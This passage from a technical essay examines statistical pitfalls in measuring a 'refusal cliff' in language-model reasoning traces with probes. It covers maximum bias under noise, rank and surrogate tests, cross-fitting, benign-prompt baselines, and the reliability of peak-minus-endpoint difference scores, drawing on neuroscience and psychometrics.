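Autocorrelation can raise or lower D, depending on what is held fixed. For a given overall spread σ, positively correlated readings give a smaller average D than independent ones because they have fewer independent chances to reach a high value. But if the size of the random steps, s, is held fixed instead, correlation usually makes D larger because deviations accumulate. With a = 0.9, σ is 2.29s, so the average D over 100 readings can be as much as 5.8s, compared with 2.5s for independent errors and about 7.4s for the random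 walk.

A longer trace raises the average D much more when the errors follow a random walk than when they are independent. Going from 100 to 10,000 readings raises it from 2.51σ to 3.85σ for independent errors with standard deviation σ, and from 7.4s to about 79s for a random walk whose steps have standard deviation s. A correction for length that works for one probe may therefore fail for another, which is a problem when comparing models.

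### Why an average curve cannot validate individual scores

Papers often plot the average trajectory over many examples. The peak of that curve is lower than the average of the individual peaks, unless every example peaks at the same position. Here are three short trajectories:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
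| Example B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Example C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Average curve | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The average D is 0.40, but the D of the average curve is 0.13. The gap comes entirely from the peaks, because the average curve ends at the average of the examples' last readings. At any fixed position, each example's reading is no higher than its own peak, so the average curve's peak cannot exceed the average of the individual peaks.

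Averaging also reduces noise. If 100 flat trajectories have independent errors, the errors in their average are a tenth as large, and so is its null D. The average curve can therefore look smooth and flat until its final drop even when the individual trajectories fluctuate so much that their D scores are mostly noise. Chrabąszcz and colleagues draw individual trajectories faintly behind their averages, which at least lets readers see how much they vary.

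A drop in the average curve does not show that every example dropped. An average fall of 0.30 could mean that each example fell by 0.30, or that half fell by 0.60 and the rest stayed level. Only the second case has real differences between examples for a per-example score to detect.

Researchers who record brain waves face the same problem when they average the response to a stimulus over many trials and then measure its peak. ERP Boot Camp's *Comparing conditions with different numbers of trials* warns against comparing peaks between conditions with unequal numbers of trials, because the one with fewer trials has a noisier average and so a higher peak. A mean over a fixed time window does not have this bias, although noise still makes it less precise. The plateau-to-end score is the equivalent for a probe trajectory, and its average is zero for a flat signal.

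### A worked example with real readings

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that neighbouring single-token readings differed by 0.26 on average, which allows a rough estimate of the average D of a flat signal. Two independent normal readings differ by 1.128σ on average, so if all the movement were independent normal noise, σ would be 0.26/1.128, or about 0.23. Over 100 tokens, a flat signal would then have an average D of 2.51 × 0.23, or about 0.58, which would look like a dramatic collapse on a scale from 0 to 1.

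The calculation shows how large the problem could be, but 0.58 is not an estimate of the noise in any particular trace. One reason is that probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the true signal were flat at 0.85 and the errors were normal with σ = 0.23, about a quarter of the readings would be above 1. Real errors near the top of the scale must therefore have a different distribution, and D depends heavily on which one. For example, if the readings jumped independently between 0 and 1, an average movement of 0.26 would mean that they were at 1 either about 85% or about 15% of the time. Over 100 tokens the maximum would be 1 in both cases, so D would average 0.15 in the first and 0.85 in the second.

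Pruszczyk and Schehr note that the maximum of many independent readings from a bounded distribution approaches the distribution's upper limit, which here is 1. Once nearly every long, noisy trace has a peak close to 1, D is almost the same as 1 − x(T). Ranking examples from highest to lowest D is then nearly the same as ranking them from lowest to highest last reading.

Part of the movement between tokens is also real signal. The text changes at each token, and the model's internal estimate of harm may rise when a dangerous detail appears and fall when the reasoning moves on to something else. Treating all of this movement as error makes the estimate of σ too large. But ignoring correlation between neighbouring errors makes it too small. If that correlation were 0.5, an average movement of 0.26 would imply a σ of 0.33 instead of 0.23. If the readings followed a random walk with steps of that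 average size, the average D over 100 steps would be about 2.4, which is impossible on this scale. To determine the null score, a researcher therefore needs the overall spread of the readings and the correlations at longer distances, as well as the average movement between neighbours.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed their trajectory features from their steadier running-maximum series, so the figure of 0.58 does not apply to those features either.

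### Ranking the endpoint among the other readings

Formulas for the average D require an estimate of σ and an assumption about how the errors are distributed. A rank test requires neither. The researcher counts the readings in the trajectory that are no higher than the last one, including the last one itself, and divides by T. If the readings are in random order, the last is equally likely to have any rank, so this fraction is a p-value, the chance of the endpoint ranking this low or lower when nothing has dropped.

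The six refusal readings in the earlier example were 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. Three of the six, counting the last one itself, are at or below the last reading, so p = 3/6 = 0.5, and the D of 0.30 is no evidence of a drop. A series needs at least 20 readings before p can be as low as 0.05.

Shuffling the readings many times and computing D for each shuffle gives the same test. Shuffling never changes the maximum, so D depends only on which reading comes last. Because the test uses ranks, applying the logistic function to the readings doesn't change the result, since the function changes their spacing but not their order.

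Autocorrelation is manageable if the trace is long compared with the distance over which readings are correlated. Economists have developed related tests for a sudden change at the end of a series. Andrews (2003), *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, covers changes that may affect only the last observation. The 2002 working-paper version requires the series to be stationary and ergodic if nothing has changed. Stationary means that the readings' statistical behaviour stays the same throughout, and ergodic means roughly that one long series reveals that behaviour. *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (2017) describes a similar test that moves whole blocks of readings to preserve their local order. Its p-values are approximately correct for stationary, weakly dependent data if whatever produces the scores does not depend on the series under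 test. A probe trained on other examples meets that last condition.

Stationarity is the assumption most likely to fail. If the signal is really a random walk, the last of 101 readings is among the lowest five about 14% of the time instead of 5%, so the test would falsely detect a drop nearly three times as often as intended. A signal that rises to a plateau causes the opposite error, because the low early readings make the endpoint look fairly high even after a real fall. Restricting the comparison to the plateau helps, provided the researcher fixes its boundaries before seeing the scores.

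The test is more informative over a whole dataset. If nothing dropped in any of 200 trajectories, about 10 of them should have p-values of 0.05 or less. Finding 80 would be strong evidence that endpoints tend to be low, even though some of them would be false alarms. But this would not show that the model suppressed the signal, because the closing template could lower every endpoint.

### Surrogate series

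A surrogate series is a random series that keeps chosen properties of the real one. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, review a widely used method based on the Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves. The researcher keeps the size of each wave, shifts the waves by random amounts and adds them back together. The sizes determine the autocorrelation, so the surrogate fluctuates at the same speeds as the original but has its peaks and dips in different places. A further step replaces the surrogate's values with the original readings in the same rank order, and repeating the two steps brings both the values and the autocorrelation close to the original's.

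The researcher makes 19 surrogates and computes the score for each. If nothing distinguishes the real series from the surrogates, the real series has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest score, so a real score above all 19 is significant at the 5% level. Testing at the 1% level requires 99 surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz advise against judging significance by how many standard deviations the real score lies from the surrogates' average, because that assumes a normal distribution. D often doesn't have one, as the random walk shows.

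For D, surrogates that reuse the original readings add nothing to the rank test, because they all have the same maximum and each reading is equally likely to land at the end. They become useful when the endpoint is an average, such as the mean of the last five readings. Five neighbouring readings can easily all be low in a slowly changing signal, but rarely in a shuffled one. Surrogates that keep the autocorrelation show how often this happens. They are also useful for the maximum drawdown, which depends on the order of all the readings.

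Schreiber and Schmitz also show that measurement can make a simple process look dramatic. They generated a smooth random series in which each value was 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, and then cubed the values. The result had striking bursts, but so did surrogates with the same values and autocorrelation. The logistic function at the end of a probe also distorts the underlying sum, although it compresses extreme values while cubing stretches them. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 in the probe's output may look sudden but be an ordinary fluctuation in the sum.

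Fourier surrogates are distorted when a series starts and ends at very different values, which matters particularly for this score. The method treats the series as though it repeated forever, with the first reading following the last, so a large difference between the two becomes a jump that was never in the data. The surrogates spread that jump over their whole length as rapid fluctuation. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend cutting the series to a stretch whose ends match, but if a trajectory stays high and then drops sharply at the end, this would remove the drop. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) instead describes attaching a mirror image of the series to its end before the transform, which makes the two ends match without discarding any readings.

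These surrogates also assume a stationary signal. If the real signal climbs once and then levels off, its surrogates will contain slow waves of similar size, and some will end low by chance. Their peak-minus-endpoint scores will then be large, so the test may miss a real drop.

### Benign prompts with the same ending

Neither ranks nor surrogates can separate a drop in refusal from a reaction to the closing template. For that, the researcher needs other prompts that end with the same tokens, and the comparison with benign prompts that Yin and colleagues made can become a formal test. For each harmful prompt, the researcher collects benign prompts whose traces have about the same number of tokens, computes D for all of them and counts how many of the benign scores are at least as large as the harmful one. With b such scores out of n,

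p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

Matching the lengths prevents a longer trace from getting a higher score just because it has more readings. Rescaling every trace to positions from 0 to 100, as Yin and colleagues did to compare trajectories, does not solve this problem by itself. If the maximum is still taken over all the original tokens, longer traces still tend to score higher. If each of the 100 positions is an average over several tokens, longer traces have more tokens per position and so less noise, which lowers their scores relative to those of shorter traces.

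Length also matters when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and find that the cliff shrinks. If the size of the cliff is the maximum minus the last reading, noise alone would produce some shrinkage. For independent normal errors, cutting a trace from 1,000 tokens to 100 lowers the average D from 3.24σ to 2.51σ. Refusals also rose, and that result doesn't have this problem because refusals are measured from the model's answers.

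A test with benign prompts assumes that, without a drop, readings fluctuate as much on benign prompts as on harmful ones. Benign probabilities near 0 have little room to fall, so the test should use the weighted sums from before the logistic function. Even then, harmful prompts may lead to more words like "weapon" that make a probe spike, which raises the maximum. Harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as questions about how a historical weapon worked, would be a closer match than ordinary conversation.

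## Choosing how to estimate the peak and the endpoint

In a flat signal of 100 readings, noise alone produces an average D of about 2.5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This bias comes entirely from the peak. Other ways of estimating the peak can reduce it, but each has a drawback, and some measure something other than a peak.

### Five estimates of the peak

The true peak is the highest of the true scores along the trace. D estimates it with the raw maximum, the highest single reading. There are at least four alternatives:

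- A high quantile, such as the 90th percentile, which is the value that 90% of the readings fall below.
- The largest rolling mean. The researcher averages every run of, say, ten neighbouring readings and keeps the highest average.
- The mean of a window fixed in advance, as in the plateau-to-end score.
- Cross-fitting, which needs two probes trained on separate data. One probe finds the position of the peak, and the other supplies the reading at that position.

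The table shows each method's average result for 100 readings with independent normal errors. All values are heights above a flat baseline, in units of σ. In the last two columns, one reading near the middle of the trace has a true value above the baseline.

| Estimate | Flat signal | One reading 2σ higher | One reading 6σ higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True peak | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Raw maximum | 2.51 | 2.73 | 6.00 |
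| 90th percentile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Largest mean of ten neighbours | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Mean of the middle 80 readings | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 0.65 | 5.99 |

The ranges for the rolling mean are lower and upper bounds. In the first two columns, the lower bounds come from splitting the trace into ten separate blocks, and the upper bounds come from treating all 91 overlapping windows as if they were independent.

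The 90th percentile overshoots a flat signal too, but the overshoot does not grow with the length of the trace. With 10,000 readings, the raw maximum would average 3.85σ and the 90th percentile still about 1.3σ. The percentile is therefore safer for comparing traces of different lengths, though not for comparing traces with different noise levels. It also misses any signal that lasts for less than a tenth of the trace.

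A rolling mean of ten readings shrinks a one-token spike to a tenth of its height. That helps if the spike is only the probe's reaction to a word like "weapon", but it understates the peak if the model's disposition really did change for one token, and the readings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

The mean of a fixed window is the only estimate in the table that is both unbiased for a flat signal and precise. Its standard deviation over 80 readings is 0.11σ, compared with 0.43σ for the raw maximum and 1σ for cross-fitting, which relies on a single reading. But a brief signal barely changes the mean, and a window that starts too early includes part of the climb towards the plateau. Because reasoning traces differ in length, the researcher would normally define the window as a share of the trace, such as from 50% to 90%.

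The scale of the readings matters for the means but not for the maximum. Weighted sums of 0 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. But the average of the sums is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Anyone who uses means therefore has to specify whether they average before or after applying the logistic function.

### Cross-fitting and its limits

The raw maximum uses the same readings to choose the peak's position and to measure its height. A position often comes out highest because its error happened to be large, and that error then inflates the estimated height. The researcher can instead choose the position with one probe and measure the height there with a second. If the two probes' errors are independent, the second probe's reading is right on average. The researcher can then swap the probes and average the two results. The endpoint should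 come from the same probe as the peak height, because otherwise a difference in level between the probes would look like a drop.

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed this approach for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from trial and error. The standard Q-learning algorithm estimates the value of a situation from the highest estimated value among the available actions. In a simulated game of roulette, where a $1 bet loses about five cents on average, one version of the algorithm still put the value of every bet above $20 after 100,000 rounds of updates. Each update had fed an inflated maximum into the next. Choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another brought the results close to the truth much sooner.

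Any remaining bias is downward. On average, the second probe gives the true value at the position the first probe chose, and no position has a true value above the true peak. Van Hasselt proved that this average falls below the true peak whenever the first probe might choose a position with a lower true value. If all positions have the same true value, every choice is correct, so the estimate is unbiased.

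In the middle column of the table, the first probe picks the raised reading only 32% of the time, so cross-fitting gives 0.32 × 2σ, or about 0.65σ. That is 1.35σ too low, while the raw maximum is only 0.73σ too high.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, found the same reversal for cross-validation, which repeats the split between choosing and measuring over several parts of the data. One simulation estimated the highest click rate among a set of advertisements whose true rates ranged from 2% to 5%. With 30 advertisements and 300,000 visitors, the raw maximum was the most accurate of the methods tested. With 3,000 advertisements and the same number of visitors, it was the least accurate, because each advertisement had fewer visitors and many had nearly the same true rate. A long plateau resembles the second case, with many positions at about the same height.

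A researcher with four probes can use some to locate the peak and the rest to measure its value. Averaging three probes to locate the peak finds it more often, but the value then comes from a single probe and is noisier. If one probe locates the peak and the other three are averaged to measure it, the value is steadier but falls further below the peak. van Hasselt found that neither arrangement was best in every setting.

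#### Why no estimate is unbiased in general

Suppose one position has a true value of 0 and another has a true value μ that can vary. The larger of the two stays at 0 until μ reaches 0 and then rises with μ, so its graph has a corner at μ = 0. The average of any estimate of this larger value computed from normally distributed readings changes smoothly with μ. A smooth curve cannot match a graph with a corner at every point, so every such estimate is biased for some values of μ.

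van Hasselt credits Blumenthal and Cohen with proving this for two normal means in 1968, and Dhariyal and colleagues with extending it in 1985 to any number of means and to many other distributions. An estimate can still be unbiased in particular cases, as cross-fitting is for a flat signal. What cannot exist is a method that is unbiased whatever the true values are.

Statisticians have therefore looked for compromises. *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means* (Blumenthal and Cohen, 1968) compares five estimates. One averages the two sample means when they are close together and takes the larger when they are far apart.

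Sun and Asano (1988), in *Estimating the Largest Mean of Three Normal Populations*, blend the maximum of three readings with their average, giving the average more weight when the readings differ little compared with the noise. When the three true means were equal and the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the raw maximum was on average 0.83 too high and the blend 0.55 too high. When one mean was 2 above the others, the maximum was on average 0.09 too high and the blend 0.19 too low.

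Sun and Asano also give a version of their formula for any number of means, but it would remove little of the bias in a reasoning trace's peak. On a flat signal of 100 readings, it puts about 99% of the weight on the raw maximum.

Computing both the raw maximum and the cross-fitted value is a more useful precaution. Averaged over a dataset, the raw maximum tends to be too high and the cross-fitted value too low, so together they give a rough range for the average true peak. van Hasselt recommends a similar comparison and treats close agreement as a sign of accuracy. The midpoint of the range is not necessarily the best estimate, because one end may be much further from the truth than the other.

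#### When two probes share their errors

This range is only valid if the two probes make independent errors, and training them on separate data does not ensure that. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) learned directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using five random splits of the training data and four models. Within each layer, the directions from different splits had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical. The paper presents this consistency as a strength of the method, but it is a problem for cross-fitting because two nearly identical probes react to the same words in the same way.

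If the two probes' errors are normal and have a correlation of r, the cross-fitted peak of a flat signal with 100 readings averages r × 2.51σ. With r = 0.97, it averages 2.43σ, so cross-fitting removes only 3% of the bias. The correlation between the errors equals the probes' cosine similarity only if activations vary equally in all directions. They generally don't, so the researcher has to measure the correlation, for example by comparing the two probes' readings over stretches where the signal should be flat.

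With separate training data, only the error that comes from the choice of training examples becomes independent. To deal with reactions to single words, a researcher could instead choose the peak from the odd-numbered tokens and read its value from the neighbouring even-numbered ones. This works if the true signal changes slowly and errors on neighbouring tokens are nearly independent, but the second condition often fails.

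### Correcting the maximum with the trace's own readings

Another idea is to keep the raw maximum and subtract the drop that would be expected by chance. The trace itself seems to offer an estimate of this: take the drop from the peak to every position and average the results. It is also the average D that the researcher would get by shuffling the readings many times. Write M for the highest reading and x̄ for the mean of the trace. Then

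average drop = (1/T) × Σ (M − x(t)) = M − x̄

D − average drop = (M − x(T)) − (M − x̄) = x̄ − x(T)

The maximum cancels, leaving the mean of the trace minus the endpoint. For the six refusal readings used earlier, the drops from 0.90 are 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30, which average 0.267. Subtracting this average from the D of 0.30 leaves 0.033, which equals the mean (0.633) minus the endpoint (0.60).

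Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores does not reintroduce the maximum. Each shuffled score is M minus one of the readings, so the shuffled scores have the same standard deviation as the readings. The standardised score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the endpoint lies below the mean of the trace.

The corrected score subtracts the endpoint from the mean of the whole trace, so it treats the whole trace as a plateau. This avoids the bias that comes from taking a maximum, but the score doesn't measure the height of the peak. It can also miss a real fall. If a signal climbs steadily from 0 to 0.80 over a long trace and then drops to 0.40 at the last token, the mean is about 0.40 and the corrected score is about 0. For measuring the average of a plateau, it is better to take the mean over a window that leaves out the climb.

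### The same problem in brain research

Psychologists who study event-related potentials had to choose between peaks and means long before anyone trained a probe. An event-related potential is the voltage that electrodes on the scalp record in response to a stimulus, averaged over many trials so that unrelated brain activity largely cancels. ERP Boot Camp's *Why mean amplitude is usually superior to peak amplitude* traces the habit of measuring the highest voltage to when researchers measured printed waveforms with a ruler and pencil. Many kept the habit after computers made other measures easy.

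Noise biases peaks but not fixed-window means. ERP Boot Camp also objects that the moment of highest voltage usually has no particular meaning. Several brain responses overlap at any moment, and theories of mental processes are more often about when a process starts or ends than when it peaks. Similarly, the usual account of the refusal cliff gives no special role to the token with the highest reading.

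Another advantage of using the mean over a window is that it comes out the same whether the researcher averages the trials before or after measuring. The order can change the peak, which is why the D of an average curve can be much smaller than the average D.

Clayson, Baldwin and Larson (2013), in *How does noise affect amplitude and latency measurement of event‐related potentials (ERPs)?*, tested the measures by adding increasing amounts of noise to published data and simulations. The mean over a fixed window was the most robust to noise. The adaptive mean, which averages a short stretch around each person's peak, was more biased but efficient when the timing of the response differed from person to person. Clayson and colleagues reported strong evidence against using peak amplitude. For probes, the closest equivalent of the adaptive mean is the largest rolling mean. Reasoning traces also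 differ in when the signal is high, as people's responses do.

An unbiased measure can still be imprecise. *Standardized Measurement Error* (Luck, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) treats bias and precision as separate properties and proposes reporting a standard error for each person's score. For one participant, the standard error of the mean amplitude was 0.56 microvolts with 80 trials and 1.28 microvolts with 20.

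There is no such simple formula for a peak, so Luck and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw trials at random with replacement, measure the peak of the averaged trials, repeat this many times and take the standard deviation of the peaks. The equivalent for a probe is to resample its training examples, retrain it and recompute D each time. This shows how much D depends on the training data but not the bias from taking a maximum, because errors inflate the peak in every repetition.

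A fixed window loses its advantage if the researcher chooses it after looking at the data. Picking the stretch where the difference looks largest lets noise influence the choice, just as taking the maximum does. Brain researchers can often take a window from earlier studies because the stimulus fixes the timing. Reasoning traces don't share a common timing, so a researcher may have to choose the plateau on one set of prompts and compute the scores on another.

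### When the maximum is the better choice

Maxima are useful for finding a brief signal in a long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of their test prompts were close to a million tokens long, with the request placed before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The results for three of the probes are below, where false alarms are harmless prompts that a probe flagged.

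| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |
| Largest rolling mean over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The mean missed almost every attack because a short request hardly changes an average over a million tokens. The maxima caught every attack but also raised an alarm on most of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues had made the long harmless prompts by adding code to short harmless requests, and had chosen each probe's alarm threshold on short prompts. The jump from 1.12% to 82.14% is what we would expect from maximum bias when the number of readings rises so steeply, although some of the added code may also have resembled an attack.

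The three probes differ in more than how they combine tokens. For example, the first is linear, while the other two contain a small neural network. A similar probe with fewer maxima had a false-alarm rate of 7.76% on long prompts, so taking a maximum does not always fail as badly as the table suggests. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-mean probe for further experiments and report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

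*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) makes a related argument about detecting factual errors in a model's answers. A wrong date may occupy only a few tokens, and averaging mixes those tokens with many uninformative ones. Averaging also weakens training. If every feature of the text is active on only a tenth of the tokens, under certain conditions the squared gradient, which measures how strongly an example can change the detector, is at least 100 times larger with a maximum than with a mean.

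Maxima have a smaller advantage over means in reasoning traces. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted whether a model's final answer would be harmful, using seven models and four kinds of training data. The average AUROC, multiplied by 100, was 92.5 with maxima, 91.3 with means and 72.0 with only the trace's last token. Maxima beat means in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and training data, but for one Gemma-4 model, maxima scored 86.2 and means scored 95.3.

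However, these maxima differ from the maximum in D. Chrabąszcz and colleagues, like Fujikawa and Sato, take the highest value of each internal feature over all tokens, then use a final layer to combine the features into one score. Different features can peak at different tokens. The final layer is also trained on these inflated values, so it can adjust for the inflation, at least in texts of similar length.

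The comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* is closer to D, because it takes the highest reading of a single probe over all tokens. It covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The last-token reading had an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.983, and the maximum scored 0.043 to 0.101 lower in all six cases.

This result does not show that maxima are bad in general. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that a direction fitted at the last token did not transfer well to the other tokens, and that one fitted on all tokens might have done better. But Yin and colleagues also trained their refusal probe on final tokens, so it has the same limitation.

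A maximum that classifies well may still be a poor estimate of the signal's level. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the examples, so adding 0.20 to every score leaves it unchanged. Taking the maximum inflates scores, but this doesn't hurt classification if it raises harmful and harmless examples about equally, and it can help if harmful texts contain more spikes. But a measured fall of 0.30 in the refusal signal depends on the level of the peak, and if the peak is 0.20 too high, most of that fall is error. A researcher can reasonably use a maximum to flag examples and a fixed-window mean to measure how far the signal fell.

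### The endpoint

Most of the random error in D comes from its single endpoint reading, so replacing the maximum with a mean removes the bias but hardly improves precision. For a flat signal with independent errors, the mean of an 80-reading plateau minus the last reading has a standard deviation of 1.01σ, compared with about 1.1σ for D. Using the mean of the last five readings as the endpoint as well reduces the standard deviation to 0.46σ.

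Correlated errors reduce the gain from averaging. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with every further step, the mean of five final readings has a standard deviation of 0.67σ instead of 0.45σ. That is about as precise as the mean of two independent readings.

The refusal cliff makes it harder to choose which readings to average. Yin and colleagues found that the fall happens within the last few tokens, so an average over those tokens can include readings from before the fall. Suppose the plateau is at 0.80 and the last five readings are 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.44, so the score would be 0.36, although the signal fell by 0.60. A better endpoint is the average over the same few tokens of the closing template in every trace, chosen by finding on separate examples where the fall usually ends.

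Using the same template tokens also keeps a constant probe error from changing the ranking of the examples. If the probe reads 0.10 too low on one of these tokens whatever the prompt, every trace contains the same error. The error does change the apparent size of the drop, so the comparison with benign prompts that end in the same template is still necessary.

The accuracy of an endpoint reading also depends on how well the probe's training examples match the text it reads. In the experiments by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the last-token probe's average AUROC over the seven models was 85.5 when they trained it on the models' own prompts and reasoning, but only 53.3, close to chance, when they trained it on responses placed in a fixed template. With maxima over the whole trace, the averages were 96.0 and 87.8, so the mismatch lowered the last-token reading's accuracy far more.

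A researcher should therefore test the probe at every position that enters the score, including the template tokens. The test should check the level of the readings as well as AUROC: among examples where the probe gives about 0.80 at a position, about 80% should be refusals. AUROC alone is not enough because a probe can separate refusals from compliances perfectly at two positions and still read 0.30 lower at one of them, which would appear in D as a drop.

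The probe is easier to test at the final positions than on the plateau, because the model's answer follows almost immediately and can serve as the label. The eventual answer is a poor label in the middle of the reasoning, where the question is whether the model would have refused at that point. Cutting the trace there and sampling several responses, as Ri and colleagues do, gives a better label. If the probe reads 0.80 on the plateau but the model refuses in only 30% of the responses sampled from there, the probe is reading too high, and part of the apparent drop comes from that error.

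## Measuring the reliability of the difference

The difference between a peak and an endpoint can rank examples poorly even when both are estimated well. Subtraction cancels the variation they share, which includes many of the real differences between examples, while the variances of their independent errors add. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how serious this problem is, usually for gain scores, which are a person's test result after some teaching minus the result before it. The same algebra applies to a peak and an endpoint.

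### Deriving the formula

Let X be the peak or plateau of each example and Y its endpoint. Each is a true score plus an error, so

X − Y = (true X − true Y) + (error in X − error in Y)

Write σX and σY for the standard deviations of X and Y across examples, ρX and ρY for their reliabilities, and r for the correlation between them. If the errors in X and Y are unrelated, their variances add:

error variance = σX²(1 − ρX) + σY²(1 − ρY)

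The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Unrelated errors contribute nothing to the covariance, so all of it comes from the true scores, and it equals r·σX·σY. Therefore

true variance = σX²ρX + σY²ρY − 2r·σX·σY

reliability of X − Y = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The table applies this to parts that each have a reliability of 0.9. The standard deviation of Y is always 1.

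| SD of X | Correlation of X and Y | True variance | Error variance | Reliability of X − Y | Correlation of X − Y with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

As the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the error variance stays at 0.2 and the true variance falls to zero, so the difference between two highly reliable measurements can consist entirely of error.

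Doubling the standard deviation of X at a correlation of 0.8 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.50 to 0.72. This gain comes largely from the difference becoming more like X, as its correlation with X alone rises from 0.32 to 0.89 (last column).

### The argument over gain scores

An observed gain contains the errors of both tests, so Lord, in papers from 1956 to 1963, estimated each person's true gain from a weighted combination of the two scores. This pulls extreme gains towards the average. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, improved on this method by adding other information about each person, but advised against estimating individual gains for most purposes. They objected to raw gains because these depend directly on the errors in the two scores. Someone who did badly on the first test through bad luck appears to have gained more. Similarly, a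 refusal signal appears to have dropped further if noise raised its peak or lowered its endpoint.

Cronbach and Furby considered four uses of gain scores: measuring the effect of a treatment, finding out what kind of person gains most, selecting individuals for special attention, and representing a concept such as learning ability. For the first two, they preferred to analyse final scores, taking initial scores into account. They thought selecting individuals by raw gains was hard to defend. Yin and colleagues do something close to this when they select training examples by the size of the refusal drop. For representing a concept, Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to give the two scores equal and opposite weights without testing other weights. A regression on the two scores can test these. They advised researchers interested in gains to "frame their questions in other ways".

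Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, replied that unreliability is no reason to avoid differences when comparing the averages of experimental groups. Under certain conditions, a significance test on differences is most powerful when their reliability is zero. Suppose 50 prompts have an average true drop of 0.20, and a researcher measures each drop with a plateau-to-end score whose error has a standard deviation of 0.10. If every prompt drops by exactly 0.20, the reliability is zero, but the average drop is 14 standard errors above zero. If the true drops vary with a standard deviation of 0.17, the reliability rises to 0.74, and the average is only 7 standard errors above zero. (With D, the researcher would have to compare the average with a null model's average instead of with zero.)

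In *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989), Humphreys and Drasgow objected that the statistical model behind this result rarely suits psychological data. Their rejoinder, *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, added that a powerful test of a difference still requires reliable measurement of the outcome itself. According to the abstract of *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993), power depends on the absolute sizes of the true and error variances, while reliability depends on their relative sizes. This distinction explains Overall and Woodward's result. Reducing the error in the 50 drops would improve both power and reliability, while making the true drops more alike would improve only power.

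#### Does everyone change alike?

Other psychometricians questioned whether gains are unreliable. The course notes *Critique of Difference Scores* give the simplest version of the argument. If nobody's true score changes between two tests, the differences contain only error and have a reliability of zero. If true scores change by different amounts, the reliability depends on how much those changes vary compared with the error. Rogosa and Willett (1983) argued in *Demonstrating the Reliability of the Difference Score in the Measurement of Change* that the low reliabilities in the standard examples follow from assuming that everyone changes by nearly the same amount.

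This assumption is implicit in the second row of the table. If the two parts each have a reliability of 0.9 and their observed scores correlate at 0.8, their true scores correlate at 0.89. The true drops then have a standard deviation of only 0.45, compared with 0.95 for the true scores of each part.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, add that textbooks usually assume the two tests have equal standard deviations. If the tests are equally reliable, this assumption makes the difference least reliable. But teaching often changes the spread of scores, for example when most students know almost nothing beforehand and learn different amounts. Converting both tests to standard scores makes their standard deviations equal, which lowers the estimated reliability. Standardising the peaks and endpoints separately before subtracting would do the same to a probe score.

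In one of Williams and Zimmerman's examples, the first test has a tenth of the second test's standard deviation, the two reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, and the true scores correlate 0.5. The difference has a reliability of 0.89, but it also correlates 0.995 with the second test, so it adds almost no information beyond that test. Unequal spreads can make a difference reliable, which counters the claim that differences are always unreliable, but they don't show that the subtraction was useful. In a 1996 comment on their paper, Humphreys also stressed that gains depend on the two scores they are computed from, which limits how researchers can use and interpret them.

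Williams and Zimmerman found another mistake in how textbooks present the formula. Textbook tables often vary the reliability of the parts while keeping their observed correlation fixed. Less error would also raise that correlation, because error hides part of the relationship between the true scores. The tables should instead keep the correlation between true scores fixed. If it is 0.20, raising the reliability of both parts from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70. In the second row of the table above, better probes that raised both reliabilities from 0.90 to 0.95 would also raise the observed correlation from 0.80 to 0.84. The reliability of the difference would then increase from 0.50 to 0.68, compared with 0.75 if the observed correlation stayed at 0.80.

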